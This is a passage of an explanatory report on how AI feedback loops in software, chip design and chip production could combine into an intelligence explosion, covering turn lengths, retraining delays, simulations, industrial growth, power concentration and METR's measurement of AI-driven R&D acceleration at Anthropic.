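The speed of a feedback loop depends on how much it gains in each cycle and how long the cycle takes. Suppose, for illustration, that software efficiency doubles every three months until it has improved about a thousandfold, or ten doublings. Software reaches that limit after two and a half years. By then, a chip design loop with a one-year cycle has completed two cycles, and a chip factory loop with a three-year cycle has not completed its first. If each chip design cycle doubles performance, effective compute has doubled twelve times, with ten of those doublings coming from software.

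People usually compare loops by their doubling time, which is the length of a turn divided by the number of doublings it brings. A factory loop that multiplies the number of chips by eight every three years has the same doubling time as a chip design loop that doubles performance every year. But the design loop can reinvest its first gain after one year, while the factory loop has nothing to reinvest for three. Ord therefore treats the length of a turn separately and calls it the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

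When a loop takes a long time to complete a turn, its new products also come from an earlier, smaller AI workforce. In the example, software progress alone multiplies the AI workforce by 16 in a year. A chip that takes a year to reach data centres was therefore designed by a workforce a sixteenth as large as the one that will use it. A software improvement with a three-month delay was designed by a workforce half as large as the one that will use it. The faster software improves, the further the products of the slower loops fall behind what AI could design by the time they arrive.

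### Turns of a fixed length

In the simple equations for a single loop, output becomes infinite at a finite date when r is above 1. Ord shows that this depends on treating the feedback as instantaneous. If every turn of the loop takes three months, only four turns fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so AI's level is still finite at the end of the year, however large the gains. Suppose each turn adds the square of AI's current level. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 over the year's four turns. If the same rule worked continuously, the level would become infinite after only three months.

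In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for an equation of the kind economists use. In their model, research effort depends on the AI that developers had some time ago, while the difficulty of finding improvements depends on how good software is now. Any fixed delay rules out infinite output, whatever the value of r. If r is above 1, the number of orders of magnitude gained eventually grows by a factor of r over each delay. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, which Li and colleagues base on estimates by Chan and colleagues, that number doubles about every 6.4 months, for example from three orders of magnitude to six.

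Within physical limits, this pace is still extremely fast. Software would go from one order of magnitude to twelve in about two years. With no delay, the same illustrative values give infinite output after about 17 months.

The formula also shows that a strong loop can make up for a long delay. The number of orders of magnitude doubles every D × ln 2 / ln r, where D is the delay. This doubling time is about 11 months for software with a three-month delay and an r of 1.2, but six months for chip technology with a one-year delay and an r of 4, Forethought's central estimate. The chip loop would take longer to get going, though, and might run into physical limits before it reached this pace.

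The proof does not cover a system that has an instantaneous feedback channel as well as the delayed one. Post-training enhancements that developers can test in a day are fairly close to an instantaneous channel, so they could make the early stages faster than the equation implies. But even a one-day delay rules out infinite output if it never gets shorter.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a speed limit from the delay. He defines a number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, that measures how much further improvement one extra improvement produces a cycle later, after allowing for progress getting harder. If it is 1.2, the effect of an extra improvement can grow by at most 20% per cycle. With a half-year cycle, the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double. More money, computing power or staff can bring the loop closer to this limit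 but can't raise it. Shortening the cycle to three months halves the minimum doubling time to just under a year.

### Turns that keep getting shorter

Infinite output at a finite date becomes possible again if the turns shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first turn takes 3 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, which never exceeds 6 months, so infinitely many turns fit into half a year. If the turns instead take 3, 3/2, 3/3, 3/4, … months, they also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so only finitely many fit before any given date.

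Ord proves that the size of the gains matters much less than one would expect. If the lengths of the turns add up to a finite total, a fixed gain in each turn is enough for infinite growth, and so are shrinking gains whose sum has no limit. If the turns don't shrink quickly enough, no gain is large enough to compensate.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a chip technology loop of this kind in 1985. In his scenario, AI researchers keep Moore's law going, and each doubling of computer speed makes them think twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord considers this instructive but impractical. Moore's law has needed more and more labour and capital, and there are limits to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips.

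The sum also assumes that every improvement arrives on schedule. Li and colleagues leave out the delay and let improvements arrive at random, more often as AI gets better. If each improvement is 1%, output becomes infinite after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each is tenfold, the range is 7 to 57 months. Li and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not forecasts, but the figures suggest that the timing is much harder to predict for a loop that advances in a few large steps than for one that advances in many small ones.

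Ord thinks other researchers have neglected a class of growth that is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, AI might improve by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. Ord's formula for this case, e^(0.05t²) after t months, gives an improvement of about 1,300-fold in the first year and more than twelve orders of magnitude over two years. Such growth could therefore use up all the room for improvement that Forethought estimates for software without becoming infinite.

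In the standard equations, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord argues that once the model includes the length of each turn, growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at all times becomes the normal case. He also warns that measurements over a limited period can't show which kind of growth is under way, since the outcome depends on how the turns behave much later. He suggests that governments might require frontier companies to report their generation times.

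### What stops the turns from shrinking

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could bring the time each turn of a loop takes arbitrarily close to zero. In the loops he considers, an AI agent can rewrite its scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task) in seconds, better training methods take months, and a successor to today's lithography machines could take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they soon run out of improvements if nothing else changes. The slower loops all include steps that need a minimum amount of time.

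If the turns eventually stop shrinking, Ord expects growth to go through several phases. Growth is exponential at first, driven by human researchers. As AI takes over, the turns get shorter and growth speeds up. When the turns reach their minimum length, growth settles into a much faster exponential, provided each turn still improves AI by the same proportion. Finally, AI approaches a ceiling and progress slows.

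For example, if each turn of the loop doubles AI's efficiency and AI shortens the turn from twelve months to one, efficiency grows 4,096-fold a year instead of twofold. Progress then stops accelerating, but it could still cover twelve orders of magnitude in about 40 months. Ord similarly points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of ordinary progress into each year.

The ceiling may be well below the physical limits. Ord's examples of lower ceilings include the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and gaps in the available training data. A software explosion could therefore end at the limits of current hardware, and further progress would need the slower loops of chip technology and chip production.

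### Does retraining stop a software explosion?

The most obvious delay in the software loop is the need to train each new frontier model from scratch. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not prevent it.

The note starts from a rough estimate that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency must double about five times before research goes twice as fast. To double the speed of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the length of training runs. One more doubling of efficiency lets them do this if they train an equally good model with half the computing power instead of a better one with the same amount. Doubling the cycle's speed therefore takes six doublings rather than five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

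With a constant r, the pace doubles after r / (r − 1) doublings of software. Retraining raises that number from five to six, which is like lowering r from 1.25 to 1.2. The loop still accelerates because the number remains finite. Retraining matters more if the acceleration would otherwise be extreme. If one doubling of software would have doubled the pace, two are now needed.

A simple simulation in the same note gives a much larger delay. In it, AI takes over the research suddenly, just after a 100-day training run. In most versions, software at first doubles about once a month, roughly ten times the recent speed. Half the computing power goes to research and half to continual retraining. After 60 days, each new unit of training computation is worth four times as much as at the start, but the model's total effective training has grown only 1.6-fold because most of it still comes from the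 original run.

The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in the simulation. In reality, some limit would stop it first.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | Not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

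In the simulation, retraining roughly triples the time if the first training run takes 100 days and about doubles it if the run takes 30. Forethought explains that these increases are much larger than the 20% from the first calculation because that calculation assumes developers shorten runs gradually as progress speeds up, so runs are already short by the time software is improving ten times as fast. The simulation starts at that speed with a long run. Training runs have recently been getting longer, so the simulation is the better guide if full automation comes soon and suddenly, although faster progress would give developers a reason to shorten runs.

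Both calculations assume that training can keep getting shorter. If it can't, the results of Ord and of Li and colleagues imply that software never becomes infinitely efficient but can still accelerate until it nears its limits. The note also leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as better tool use or running a model more efficiently. These could make an explosion faster than the table suggests.

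If a chip loop runs at the same time, developers could use less of their software progress to shorten retraining runs. Doubling the computing power for a training run shortens it as much as doubling its efficiency, if the work can be spread over more chips. If software doubles once a month, five doublings take five months. At its 2025 pace of one doubling every seven or eight months, the world's computing power would grow by about two thirds of a doubling in that time, so it could supply much of the extra doubling that retraining requires.

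### Can software shorten the other delays?

Software progress could also speed up the slow loops, as in the "rapid" scenario. Once the quick improvements run out, Davidson and colleagues expect anyone who wants fast progress to move on to the loop with the next-shortest delay and to try to shorten the delays, for instance by inventing faster ways to build fabs.

In the opening example, the first turn of the factory loop takes three years. Suppose that after one year AI has become good enough to do the remaining work in half the time. The last two years shrink to one, so the new fabs start production six months before software runs out of room to improve, instead of six months after. Progress in the fast software loop has made the two loops overlap, which they would not have done with the original delays.

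The steps that AI can't speed up, which could include permits and the settling-in period of a new fab, limit how far a delay can shrink. If these steps make up a fifth of the three-year turn, and AI does everything else ten times as fast, the turn falls to about ten months. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the turn would still take about seven months. Past a certain point, better software does little to speed up the slow loops unless someone also finds a way round the fixed steps.

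If the delays don't shrink, the slow loops determine the overall speed once software levels off. In the example, software doubles four times a year, chip design once a year and the number of chips once every three years. All three loops together would average about 5.3 doublings a year, but without software this falls to 1.3, a quarter of the speed. A thousandfold gain, which took software alone two and a half years, would then take about seven and a half. Progress could still speed up again later, but the first evidence of that would take years to appear because each cycle of the factory loop takes so long.

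Burtsev models a related problem, in which software gets ahead of the computing power needed to deploy it. His scenario has two thresholds, one for broad competence and one for much greater performance on the same tests, which needs 100 times as much computing power. Available computing power grows at 25% a year, and software alone would need about 12 years to get from the first threshold to the second. If available computing power starts at eight times what the first threshold requires, it never holds software back on the way to the second. If it starts at only twice that requirement, it takes about 16 years to reach the level needed, so the slower physical growth determines when AI crosses the second threshold.

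The assumed 25% growth rate is far below the recent rate. If computing power tripled every year, as it did in 2025, the 16 years would shrink to less than four, and software would be the slower of the two. But in Burtsev's most rapid scenario, software needs less than six months between the thresholds, so computing power would be slower even if it tripled every year. Rapid software progress makes it more likely that chips and power will limit the overall speed soon afterwards.

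### How fast could progress become?

Davidson and colleagues also estimate a theoretical maximum speed. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, effective compute takes three years to grow 1,000-fold. If it doubled every day, the same growth would take ten days, about 100 times as fast. They find this conceivable but don't predict it, since regulation, technical problems or physical limits could keep the peak speed much lower.

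Davidson and colleagues' case for software rests on the quickest post-training enhancements. They cite an estimate that one such enhancement is worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute, which is only two to five doublings. At one doubling a day, AI would have to find another of that size every two to five days, and they accept that such enhancements would eventually run short. After that, the time needed to train new models would limit the speed.

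One estimate of how fast chip production could double is based on fruit flies. In warm conditions a fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. One pair could become 202 adults in eight days, which is a doubling time of a little over a day. Every fly has a brain, so the flies' total computing power doubles just as quickly, which shows that a physical system can copy its own computing hardware within days.

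The comparison with flies doesn't show that factories could multiply useful chips as quickly. Davidson and colleagues point out that a fly's brain can't run whatever software someone gives it, and that more flexible hardware may take longer to make. But they also note that evolution probably didn't find the fastest way to copy computing power. Flies also need a ready supply of food to multiply this fast. A chip industry that doubled every day would likewise have to double its mines, refineries and power supply, or draw on very large stocks.

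Davidson and colleagues are least sure about chip technology. They see no obvious reason it couldn't keep up if factories could make chips in a day, so this part of the estimate also depends on the fruit fly argument.

The loops also need enough room to improve to reach such a speed. With a constant r of 1.2, software's doubling time halves after every six doublings. To get from one doubling a month to one a day, software would have to double about 29 times, which uses almost nine of the estimated twelve orders of magnitude by which it can improve. Since r would probably fall as software improved, software alone might never get there. All three loops together, whose central values of r add up to more than 6, would need only about six doublings if there were no delays. For the combined loops, delays are therefore a bigger obstacle than limited room to improve.

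The maximum speed could not last long either. If effective compute doubled every day, it would take 76 days to grow by the 23 orders of magnitude that Forethought considers possible on Earth. Growth in the number of chips alone would exhaust the available energy in about 17 days.

Growth this fast at the peak could still follow a much slower start. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "fast takeoff" as a move from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues think this is very unlikely, because computing power is limited and new models take months to train. They add that a model of takeoff speeds published by Epoch AI gives a transition of months even with very aggressive assumptions.

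## How many years would the full sequence take?

Forethought estimates that effective compute could grow by 23 orders of magnitude on Earth before all three loops ran into physical limits. At the recent pace of about one order of magnitude a year, that would take about 23 years. If the pace doubled every five years, it would take about ten years, and if it doubled every two years, just over six. Even the recent pace depends on companies buying many more chips each year, which they can't keep doing for decades unless the economy also grows much faster. Any estimate of the total time therefore needs assumptions about when AI progress speeds up and how fast industry can expand.

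### Three patterns of overlap

The three scenarios that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible differ in how far the loops overlap.

In the gradual scenario, the feedback loops in software and chip technology are too weak to sustain acceleration even together, so AI progress accelerates only once AI and robots also take over chip production. Because of the long lags, the explosion starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. Effective compute was already doubling every three or four months in the early 2020s, so for some years the explosion would look like ordinary progress. It later becomes extremely fast, with a doubling time of months or less.

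The gradual scenario requires the returns to software and chip research to add up to less than 1, even with AI doing all the work. Forethought's central estimates are 1.2 for software and about 4 for chips, so something would have to weaken both loops at once. One possibility is a shortage of experiments that extra AI labour can't make up for.

In the bumpy scenario, software progress slows after about a thousandfold improvement, and the chip loops, which start later, eventually become extremely fast. For this to happen, software research would have to hit diminishing returns early, while AI was still some way from taking over chip research. This is possible even if returns aren't low at the start. If r starts at 1.33 and falls linearly to zero over software's twelve orders of magnitude of improvement, it reaches 1 after three of them, and progress slows from then on.

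In the rapid scenario, software gains six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the chip loops are running fast before software progress noticeably slows. By the same straight-line rule, this would require r for software to start at 2 or more, well above the central estimate but within Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6. AI would also have to find ways around the slow steps in manufacturing, and governments would have to let companies build.

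As a rule of thumb, three orders of magnitude bring one jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. By that measure, the surge in the bumpy scenario amounts to one such jump and the surge in the rapid scenario to at least two. The physical limits leave room for about four jumps from software, two from chip technology and two from chip production on Earth. Davidson and colleagues point out that people have done little strategic thinking about the gradual and bumpy scenarios, in which significantly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion.

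Their rough odds of acceleration are 50% with software alone, 75% with chip technology added and 90% with all three loops. If adding a loop never prevents acceleration, these odds imply a 25% chance that acceleration needs both software and chip technology, a 15% chance that it needs all three loops, and a 10% chance that it doesn't last even with all three. The gradual scenario corresponds to the 15%, while the bumpy and rapid scenarios mostly share the 50% chance that software alone is enough.

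In the 25% case, which has no scenario of its own, software research would speed up when AI took it over, then slow down until AI took over chip research too. From the outside, this would look much like the bumpy scenario with a smaller first surge.

### A simulation that ends within six years

In the network model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, several loops run together, and growth becomes infinite within six years of a one-time shock. The paper calls this a singularity. In the shock, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. At the start of the simulation, software is improving at 110% a year and hardware at 37%. If these are continuous rates, software becomes 3 times as efficient each year and hardware 1.45 times, close to the recent trends. The model also includes depreciation, so some investment only replaces worn-out equipment.

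Two equations reproduce most of this result. Let s be the growth rate of software, h the growth rate of hardware and f the share of hardware research that AI does:

rate of change of s = s × h

rate of change of h = h × (f × (s + h) − h/5)

AI labour grows at s + h, because better software and better chips both add to it. With an r of 1, diminishing returns in software cancel the contribution of s, so s itself grows at the rate h. AI adds f × (s + h) to the growth of hardware research effort, while each 1% improvement in hardware makes the next one 0.2% harder to find. These equations assume that doubling research effort doubles the pace of improvement, and they leave out the rest of the economy.

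| AI's share of hardware research | Years to infinite growth, starting at 110% and 37% | Years if both start at half those rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | Never |
| 5% | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 6.9 |

The full model gets there about a year sooner with 5% automation, presumably because a growing economy pays for more chips. The last column shows that halving the starting rates doubles the wait. Those rates are too high if much of the recent growth in software and hardware came from budget increases that can't continue.

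If AI did no hardware research, growth would not become infinite, but after six years software would still be improving about six times as fast as at the start. This is because people would keep making better chips, and each better chip would run more AI researchers. Human chip engineers also account for most of the early acceleration in the 5% case. After just under four years, software in that case is improving 4.5 times as fast as at the start, compared with 3.4 times if AI did no hardware research. So for most of the period, the simulation shows an AI-driven software loop combined with ordinary progress in chips, and the chip technology loop matters mainly in the last two years.

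The simulation has no lags for training models or building anything, so its date is too early. In the two-equation version, software is doubling every three months after about two and a half years, and from then on it doubles faster than a company can train a new model today. By the sixth year it doubles every 11 or 12 days. Lags would stretch the second half of the simulation much more than the first. They would also weaken AI's contribution to hardware, which lifts the system above the threshold. With any fixed delay, growth would no longer become infinite at a finite date.

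The two-equation version also assumes constant returns to research, so by the sixth year its software has improved by about 14 orders of magnitude, more than Forethought thinks is physically possible. If r for software instead falls linearly from 1 to 0 over twelve orders of magnitude of improvement, the left-hand side of the explosion condition drops from 1.33 to just below 1 after about four of them, and progress stops accelerating. AI would then have to do more than 5% of hardware research to keep the explosion going.

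The simulation fixes the automation shares at the start, but AI that had improved so much would probably be doing more than a twentieth of the work outside software by then. Six years is therefore a fair guide to how quickly the loops could combine only if chip research is automated within a few years of software research and new designs reach data centres without long delays.

### Models with one loop and with several

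Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 was an early attempt to combine several loops in one calculation. As AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, the model starts from a brain-based estimate of the training compute needed for human-level AI. It splits software and hardware research into many tasks and lets AI take them over as effective compute grows. The takeoff runs from the point where AI can do 20% of the tasks to the point where it can do all of them. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

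Epoch AI's GATE (2025) uses a similar method and adds a model of the economy, so that income from automation pays for more chips. According to 80,000 Hours, GATE's default run starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks. Five years later, GDP has doubled and is growing at 20% a year. After 15 years, GDP is 30 times larger, 500 billion AI workers are running, and growth has reached 50% a year. This is close to the gradual scenario, but that scenario tracks AI rather than GDP, which could lag well behind AI capabilities if most of the new computing power went into research.

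Davidson and Houlden's 2025 estimates cover only the software loop, with a fixed stock of chips. 80,000 Hours reports that Davidson thought a software explosion would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. If a year of progress means a tenfold rise in effective compute, three years' worth is three orders of magnitude, the size of the surge in the bumpy scenario, and ten years' worth would be well into the rapid scenario. Chan and colleagues also cover only software. They calculate that if r stayed at its historical values of 1.2 to 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

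The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models AI research in three stages. AI first takes over all coding at a leading company, then matches the best human researchers in "research taste" (choosing and interpreting experiments), and finally improves itself without people. The model includes only the software feedback loop, so the company's computing power grows but AI doesn't speed up that growth. In some runs the last stage takes months. In others the explosion stalls, and AI needs more computing power to reach superintelligence.

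With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance that it takes under three years. Lifland's own estimates are 30% and 60%, higher mainly because the model leaves out AI's work on chip research, chip production and the wider economy, and because AI companies could switch to research that needs less computing power. He adds only 4 percentage points for the first year but 17 for the first three, which fits the expected lags, since the hardware loops have little time to contribute within a year and much more within three. His adjustment is a judgement, though, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, writes that he trusts the model less on how fast takeoff goes than on when it starts.

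The starting date is itself uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the original AI Futures model for being sensitive to a single parameter, which describes whether each doubling of the length of task AI can handle is easier than the last. Changing that parameter could move the model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. The group has since revised the model, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives slightly shorter timelines with somewhat more confidence.

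| Model | Where AI's gains feed back | When the clock starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | Software, hardware and the wider economy | AI does all software research and 5% of other work | Infinite growth within six years |
| GATE | AI research, investment in chips and the wider economy | AI can do 10% of economically important tasks | GDP doubles in 5 years and is 30 times larger after 15 |
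| Davidson and Houlden | Software | AI does all AI research | Most likely three years of progress in one |
| Chan and colleagues | Software | AI does all AI research | Pace rises tenfold in about 1.5 years if r holds |
| AI Futures Project | Software, while computing power grows on a set path | AI does all coding at a leading company | Superintelligence within three years: 43% in the model, 60% in Lifland's judgement |

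The models with several loops give longer durations than the software models, but much of the difference comes from the periods they measure. GATE starts when people still do 90% of economic tasks and ends when the whole economy has changed. A software model starts once AI has taken over AI research and ends before anyone needs a new fab. The software models can therefore describe the first part of the sequence, while the others cover what comes before and after.

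80,000 Hours describes the same split among forecasters. Those who expect a fast takeoff think a software explosion will take 3 to 12 months, followed by an industrial expansion. Those who expect a slow one doubt that the software loop can sustain itself and think chips and robots will drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. The article's author thinks a software feedback loop is more likely than not, but also considers a different order quite likely. In that scenario, AI progress slows after 2028 as computing power gets harder to expand, but AI still earns enough to keep investment going. The last obstacles to automating AI research are overcome in the 2030s, and the software loop starts with some of the slow industrial work already done, because the world has many more chips and robots by then.

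### How fast could factories and robots multiply?

The end of the sequence depends on heavy industry. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect industry to grow in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers. With current physical technology and AI doing all the cognitive work, the factories and robots could copy themselves about once a year. In the last stage, very small machines build things to order at speeds limited only by physics.

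*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) also gets a doubling time of about a year, using more detailed data. It starts from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment and buildings each industry owns. Binder adds robots and chips as goods that replace workers, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow. Capital doubles in a year if each year's surplus output, after materials and wear, is about 70% of the capital that produced it and is all immediately reinvested in more capital. Today, extra factories would have no one to work in them, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce instead of reinvesting it.

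A tenfold increase in the cost of robots would hardly change the growth rate. With construction delays included, the doubling time would be well under two years. If people consumed half the output, production would double every 20 months. The incentive to build would be strong, because a $30,000 robot that replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of work day and night.

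These growth rates apply to an economy that already consists mainly of automated industry. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, because today's economy has few robots and not enough machine tools to make more of them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI are more cautious about the early years. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, they consider what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. Factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Humanoid robots also need precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force, and current world output is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Companies made roughly 16,000 humanoids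 in 2025. Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million if suppliers expand aggressively. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories could make 100 million to a billion robots a year if they converted, but they would still need enough gearboxes.

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Their figures therefore describe the years before the chip production loop starts, while Binder's annual doubling describes the years after. The estimates are compatible, and together they suggest several years of slow growth followed by much faster growth.

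Critics have also questioned whether the fast phase would happen. In Forethought's podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder argued that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. The person who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum thought his analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was. That seems right, because the tables show how fast an automated economy could grow if its owners reinvested nearly everything, not whether governments and investors would choose this. Binder replies that any state that banned the robots would see a neighbour get rich, which makes a lasting worldwide ban unlikely but doesn't rule out years of delay.

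80,000 Hours adds that financial market prices don't currently seem to reflect an expectation of faster growth and that economists remain sceptical. Many expect tasks that machines can't do to hold growth back. Binder accepts that some such tasks may remain but thinks they would matter only late in the process. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers could move to it from all the others, and production could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limited it. This holds only if the displaced workers can do the remaining task, which is doubtful if it takes years of training.

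Industrial doubling times give a rough estimate of how long the full sequence would take. AI companies could raise their share of the world's energy by outbidding other users, but Forethought's limit for chip production also assumes that total energy grows 3,000-fold, which takes almost twelve doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take about twelve years, or perhaps fifteen with the slow start. It would probably take longer, because Forethought's limit relies on solar power, and Binder estimates that an economy without fossil fuels would double closer to every two years at today's production costs. That would bring the total to more than twenty years.

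New technology could shorten this a great deal. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week, which would mean twelve doublings in twelve weeks. Nobody has built machines that copy themselves nearly this fast, so the last part of the sequence could take anywhere from months to decades. AI could become far more capable than people long before then, since software and chip technology provide 18 of the 23 orders of magnitude.

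### Who controls an explosion that needs factories

Who controls progress depends partly on which loops drive it. If software alone is enough, Davidson and colleagues expect the owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms to be in control. Most AI computing power and most leading developers are in the United States, so a software explosion would most likely happen there. If it were large enough to put the leader far ahead, power could end up with one country or even one company.

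An explosion that also needs better chips would depend on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The owners of AI chips and algorithms would still be in direct control, but their suppliers could influence the pace and the terms. A full-stack explosion would also depend on mining, construction and energy production. Davidson and colleagues think this makes China and the Gulf states more likely to be heavily involved, since they can expand industry quickly and have permissive regulation. Authoritarian countries might have a general advantage here. In their podcast, Davidson and MacAskill raise the possibility that such a country could achieve industrial dominance even if another country reached human-level AI first.

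Spreading power over more countries and companies needn't give ordinary people more of it. Binder argues that governments have had to treat their citizens with some respect because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, and that a fully automated economy would end this need. Fast industrial growth could also concentrate power again. If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years before an otherwise equal rival will produce four times as much.

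Chan and colleagues see a similar danger in a software explosion, which could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They warn that rivals who fear this might threaten or attack first. A slower explosion would give other countries more time to catch up, but also more time to act on that fear.

The amount of overlap affects how much influence chip suppliers would have. In the bumpy scenario, the company with the best software would spend years needing better chips that it couldn't make itself. TSMC, ASML and their governments could use that time to bargain over access, prices or safety rules. In the rapid scenario, the company's AI would be speeding up chip manufacturing before software progress had slowed, so the suppliers might have only months to bargain before the company found ways to do without them.

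## Are the loops already running together?

By late 2026, AI was doing much of the work in software research and a little of the work in chip design, and revenue from AI was helping to pay for new chips. All of this is feedback in a weak sense, because better AI makes the next improvement come sooner. But a loop sustains acceleration only if progress would keep speeding up with a fixed number of people and chips. The most detailed measurements are about software, and most come from one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

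### How much of the research does AI do?

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May. Its staff were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the Mythos Preview model beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

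In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In a sceptical essay for the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam points out that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's chart but completes none of them autonomously.

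Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code implies Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done. Research grows less than code because code is only part of research. For example, if code and everything else a researcher does matter equally, the simplest standard formula gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes wordier code, the true gain is smaller. Others at METR dispute his assumptions.

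OpenAI's models look less impressive in the company's data on its own research tasks. They succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam calculates that they reached 80% success on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that they did no better in July than their average for the first seven months of the year. On METR's benchmark, Mythos Preview reached 80% on coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest. The flat trend is harder to interpret, because researchers who trust their models more may give them trickier tasks of the same length.

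AI agents show other weaknesses on longer projects. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a test in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. They handled the engineering but did not switch approaches when one had clearly failed. An AI with this weakness can save researchers a lot of time, but it still needs them to choose the direction.

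### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest outside look at the software loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks from August to October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews.

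METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

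*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR adds other companies' models. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

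Unreleased models also affect the estimate of the acceleration. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put it at 1.7, and data on newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still see a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

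METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Taken literally, 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier pace is about 0.7, so without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

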